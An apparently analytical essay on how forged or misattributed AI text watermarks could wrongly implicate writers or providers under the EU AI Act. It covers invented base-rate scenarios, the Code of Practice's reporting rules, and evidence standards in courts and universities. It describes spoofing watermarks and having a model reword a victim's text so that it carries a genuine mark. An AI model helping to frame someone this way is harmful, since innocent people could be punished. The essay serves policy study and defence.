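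Most critics make only part of this argument, but Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) come closest to making all of it in *AI Watermarking*. They imagine someone accusing a provider of generating an offensive image and citing the provider's own watermark as evidence. They object that most watermarks are unfit for that purpose because an attacker can learn to forge them. They also reviewed 43 American and EU bills and laws up to January 2025. Ten addressed how hard a watermark should be to remove, but none addressed how hard it should be to forge. A European Parliament briefing had given EU lawmakers some warning by describing spoofing in 2023, the year before the AI Act became law. Fábrega and colleagues don't oppose mandates, but they want lawmakers to decide what a watermark is for before requiring one.

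Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, describes how a forger could discredit a developer by spreading antisemitic text that carries the developer's watermark. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues instead that the EU is fighting a threat that never really materialised and harming people who use AI properly. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine.

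Monash Lens calls the EU rule a good thing despite its risks, and CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, defends both the rule and Anthropic's way of complying with it. The main argument for a mandate is that providers have little commercial reason to mark their text. OpenAI built a text watermark but held it back, and Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would leave ChatGPT if it had one. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* offers a more modest defence, that watermarks can identify most output from popular models but are "of limited use in high-stakes settings". The forgery argument does not undermine this defence, which does not rely on watermarks as proof of anything serious.

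### How well the argument holds up

Google was watermarking Gemini's text two years before the law required it, so the risk of forgery existed before the mandate. The mandate made that risk more serious by requiring detection as well as marking. A forged watermark can support an accusation only if someone can check for it, and the Code of Practice obliges its signatories to give police, journalists and universities a way to do so. But a watermark also becomes less incriminating as it becomes more common. If half the emails in an office carry Claude's watermark, finding it in one more would do the sender little harm.

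Defenders can also reply that Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark text but doesn't require a judge or a dean to treat the mark as proof. Even under the Act, a mark doesn't establish that a publisher broke the rules. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the separate duty to label AI text applies only to published text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, and doesn't apply if a human has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A regulator that finds a mark in an unlabelled news article might therefore be justified in questioning the publisher, but not in fining it on the mark alone.

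This reply is right about the law but barely covers how people will behave. A busy disciplinary panel may well treat a match as proof of guilt, whatever the AI Act requires. This prediction is still hard to test because Anthropic has opened its detector only to selected organisations.

Forgery also takes skill and a motive. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a learned forgery of Claude's or Gemini's watermark, and few people would collect thousands of chatbot answers to get a classmate into trouble. Far more people want to remove watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool claiming to remove Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The need for skill is a weak barrier in the long run, since one capable person can write a forgery tool for everyone else. Lack of motive is a better barrier, but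 it gives the least protection to those most likely to have enemies, such as politicians and the AI companies themselves.

The best reply is that without watermarks, accusers use detectors that judge a text by its style, and these also make mistakes. Betts (2026), in *The AI Detection False Economy*, ran an article written without AI through several of them and got scores of 100%, 78% and 42% AI. Some may be much more accurate. According to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*, the detection company Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. But a style detector can flag an honest person's unaltered text, and someone who writes plainly can do little about it, whereas a forger would have to change the words of a finished essay to make a watermark detector flag it.

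Planting text under someone's name can fool a style detector too, and any chatbot's output is enough. For an honest writer whose own work is being examined, a well-calibrated watermark detector is better than a style detector. That advantage disappears if the university runs both and brings a case whenever either one flags the text.

### Genuine marks on human work

The argument is much stronger if it doesn't assume that anyone has to steal the watermark. Someone who wants to make a colleague's report look machine-written can ask Claude to reword or translate it. The result carries a genuine watermark, from which a reader may wrongly conclude that the colleague had a chatbot write the report.

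Better watermarks don't prevent this trick. Changing the key every day would make no difference, and a forgery test would correctly find no forgery. But the trick works only if the model is willing to write the text, so it is little use for falsely attributing bomb-making instructions to a provider. As with a forged paraphrase, the culprit also has to pass the new version off as the victim's.

False attribution will usually happen without anyone intending it. A co-author may use Claude to tidy a joint paper without telling the other authors, or a translator may use it without telling the client. CREATe advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even partially. That is sensible for people who control every stage of their writing, but it doesn't protect the other authors or the client. It is also a greater burden for people who write in a second language,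 a concern OpenAI raised in 2024 when it explained why it had not released its own watermark.

Earp and three colleagues argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that even perfect detection might be a poor guide to how much a human contributed to academic work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) similarly says that Anthropic's watermark solves "the wrong provenance problem". These objections would stand even if forgery were impossible, and they probably apply to far more people than forgery does.

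### What a mark proves once forgery is possible

These invented figures show how forgery changes the meaning of a match. Suppose 10,000 people are under suspicion and 2,000 of them had AI write their text. The detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags one honest text in 1,000. Forged watermarks register as a match 80% of the time, roughly the success rate in the 2024 green-list experiments.

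If nobody has framed anyone, the detector flags 1,900 AI users and 8 honest writers, so a flagged person has a 0.4% chance of being innocent. If forgers have framed 100 of the honest writers, the detector flags 80 of them, plus about 8 of the other 7,900, and the chance that a flagged person is innocent rises to about 4%.

| Invented scenario | AI users flagged | Honest writers flagged | Chance that a flagged person is innocent |
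|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody framed | 1,900 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 1% of suspects framed | 1,900 | 88 | 4% |
| 10% of suspects framed | 1,900 | 807 | 30% |
| 10% framed, false positive rate of one in a million | 1,900 | 800 | 30% |
| Nobody framed, but 5% of suspects had AI translate their own work | 1,900 | 483 | 20% |

Once forgers have framed a tenth of the suspects, cutting the detector's false positive rate on ordinary text a thousandfold barely reduces the share of accusations that are wrong, even on the generous assumption that it still catches 95% of AI text. The last row involves no forgery, but counting translation as innocent still produces an error rate of one in five.

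Real detectors may do worse on short texts, even without forgery. In Nemecek and colleagues' 200-token test, the detector caught 39% of marked text and had a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, in a group of 2,000 AI users and 8,000 honest writers, it would flag 780 AI users and 80 honest writers, so about 9% of those flagged would be innocent.

The share of suspects whom someone has framed is the hardest figure to estimate, and it depends heavily on where the text came from. It is probably close to zero when a university tests every essay that students upload from their own accounts, but it could be large when the text arrives as an anonymous tip. No detector can measure how a text arrived, so knowing this gives an investigator additional evidence.

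### Denying a true mark

Forgery also gives guilty people an excuse. A student who did have Claude write an essay can claim that someone forged the watermark, and so can a provider whose chatbot produced something dangerous. In the scenario where 1% of suspects are framed, about 96% of the people with a match had AI write their text, but any of them could blame a forger.

The excuse that a watermark was forged should carry little weight on its own. A student who uploaded the essay personally would have to explain how a forger's wording got into it. A provider's denial is harder to assess, because the provider would be investigating an accusation against itself. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a person wrongly flagged by the detector can challenge the result only through the tools of the company that produced it.

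### What detection reports have to disclose

Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive" and adds that someone may have changed the text or combined it with other material after Claude processed it. Its published list of limitations doesn't mention deliberate forgery.

The European Commission's Code of Practice covers forgery in its rules on testing but not in its rules on reporting results. Measure 2.1 lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, because the results may mislead the public. Forgery is also a good reason to restrict access, since having a detector made it almost certain to succeed in the 2024 experiments. Universities, journalists and the police must have free access, but an accused student has no such right, so the accuser may be able to run the test when the student cannot.

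The same measure entitles users to a digitally signed copy of a result on request. The copy must include the time of the test and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. If a forger has swapped someone's file, the signed copy shows which version the detector examined. The provider must delete the submitted text straight after the test, so an accuser who doesn't save the signed copy may have no reliable record.

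Measure 2.3 requires results to be easy to understand and to identify the type of mark behind them, but it does not require an error rate or a warning about forgery. Under measure 3.2, providers measure error rates on ordinary texts. Measure 3.3 covers forgery in its tests against copying, which also check whether anyone has modified a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". Providers choose which attacks are plausible enough to test. Under measure 4.2, they may, but need not, have outside experts attack their systems. Regulators can ask for the compliance documents, but the Code gives an accused person no right to see them.

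In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) propose a more informative report. The provider would collect texts that it knows to be marked or unmarked and that match the disputed text in language, length and amount of editing, then compare the disputed text's score with both groups. Suppose 3 of 999 unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed one. Counting the disputed text itself gives 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. This is below a 1% limit, so at that limit the provider can rule out that the text belongs with the unmarked group.

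The provider would set separate limits on how often it wrongly attributes a mark and how often it wrongly rules one out, and would report attribution as supported, not supported or inconclusive. In a simplified simulation with limits of 1% and 10%, the result was inconclusive for two-thirds of marked 200-token texts after a tenth of the words had been changed, an uncertainty that a yes-or-no detector would have hidden. Attribution was supported for only 24%.

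The 1% limit holds only if the disputed text resembles the texts in the comparison group. A forged text doesn't, because someone wrote it to score high. A good forgery would therefore come out as "supported". Delbianco and colleagues want providers to publish the results of spoofing tests alongside their error rates. They would also bar reports from presenting any score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Both rules would improve on the Code, but they wouldn't produce an error rate that covers forgery.

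### Courts and universities

As of early December 2026, no published court judgment or university ruling appears to have depended on a text watermark. The rules that American federal courts apply to other technical evidence give some idea of how judges might handle watermark evidence.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since a December 2023 amendment, it has expressly required the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method and whether it has a known error rate. A watermark expert could cite the error rates from published experiments on SynthID-Text. The expert would find it harder to give an error rate for Claude's or Gemini's detector, whose calibration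 is secret, and nobody could give a rate for forgery.

A judge should also ask when the provider chose its key. Fábrega and colleagues point out that someone can construct a key to match a finished image, and the same method works on text. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold, about three random keys in 100,000 would match any given text, so a dishonest provider would need roughly 33,000 attempts. Proof that the provider fixed the key before the dispute began would rule this out.

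A party might instead submit a detector's printout without calling an expert. Under Rule 901, they would still need evidence that the printout is what they claim, which for an automated process can mean showing that the process gives accurate results. A proposed Rule 707 would go further and hold machine-generated evidence to the Rule 702 standard even when no expert presents it. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, and public comments closed in February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

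Universities are the more worrying setting because they often need to find only that misconduct was more likely than not. In the hypothetical scenario where 10% of suspects are framed, there is a 70% chance that a person whose text matches the watermark had AI write it. That is far too low for a criminal conviction, but high enough for a university panel that relies on the match alone. Three in ten of the people such a panel punished would be innocent.

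A careful panel would first check what the rules forbid. If students may use AI to proofread or translate, a mark may result from permitted use. The panel would then compare the hash on the signed result with that of the submitted file, and look at drafts, the document's editing history and how well the student can explain the work. Drafts aren't conclusive either, since people can fabricate them, but a long editing history is hard to fake after the fact.

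If the student says that someone forged the mark, the panel should ask the provider to search its records and, if there is enough text, to run a forgery test. To contest the result, the student needs to see the score and the error rates and to have an independent researcher with access to the detector repeat the test. If the provider won't cooperate, the panel should not find against the student on the mark alone.
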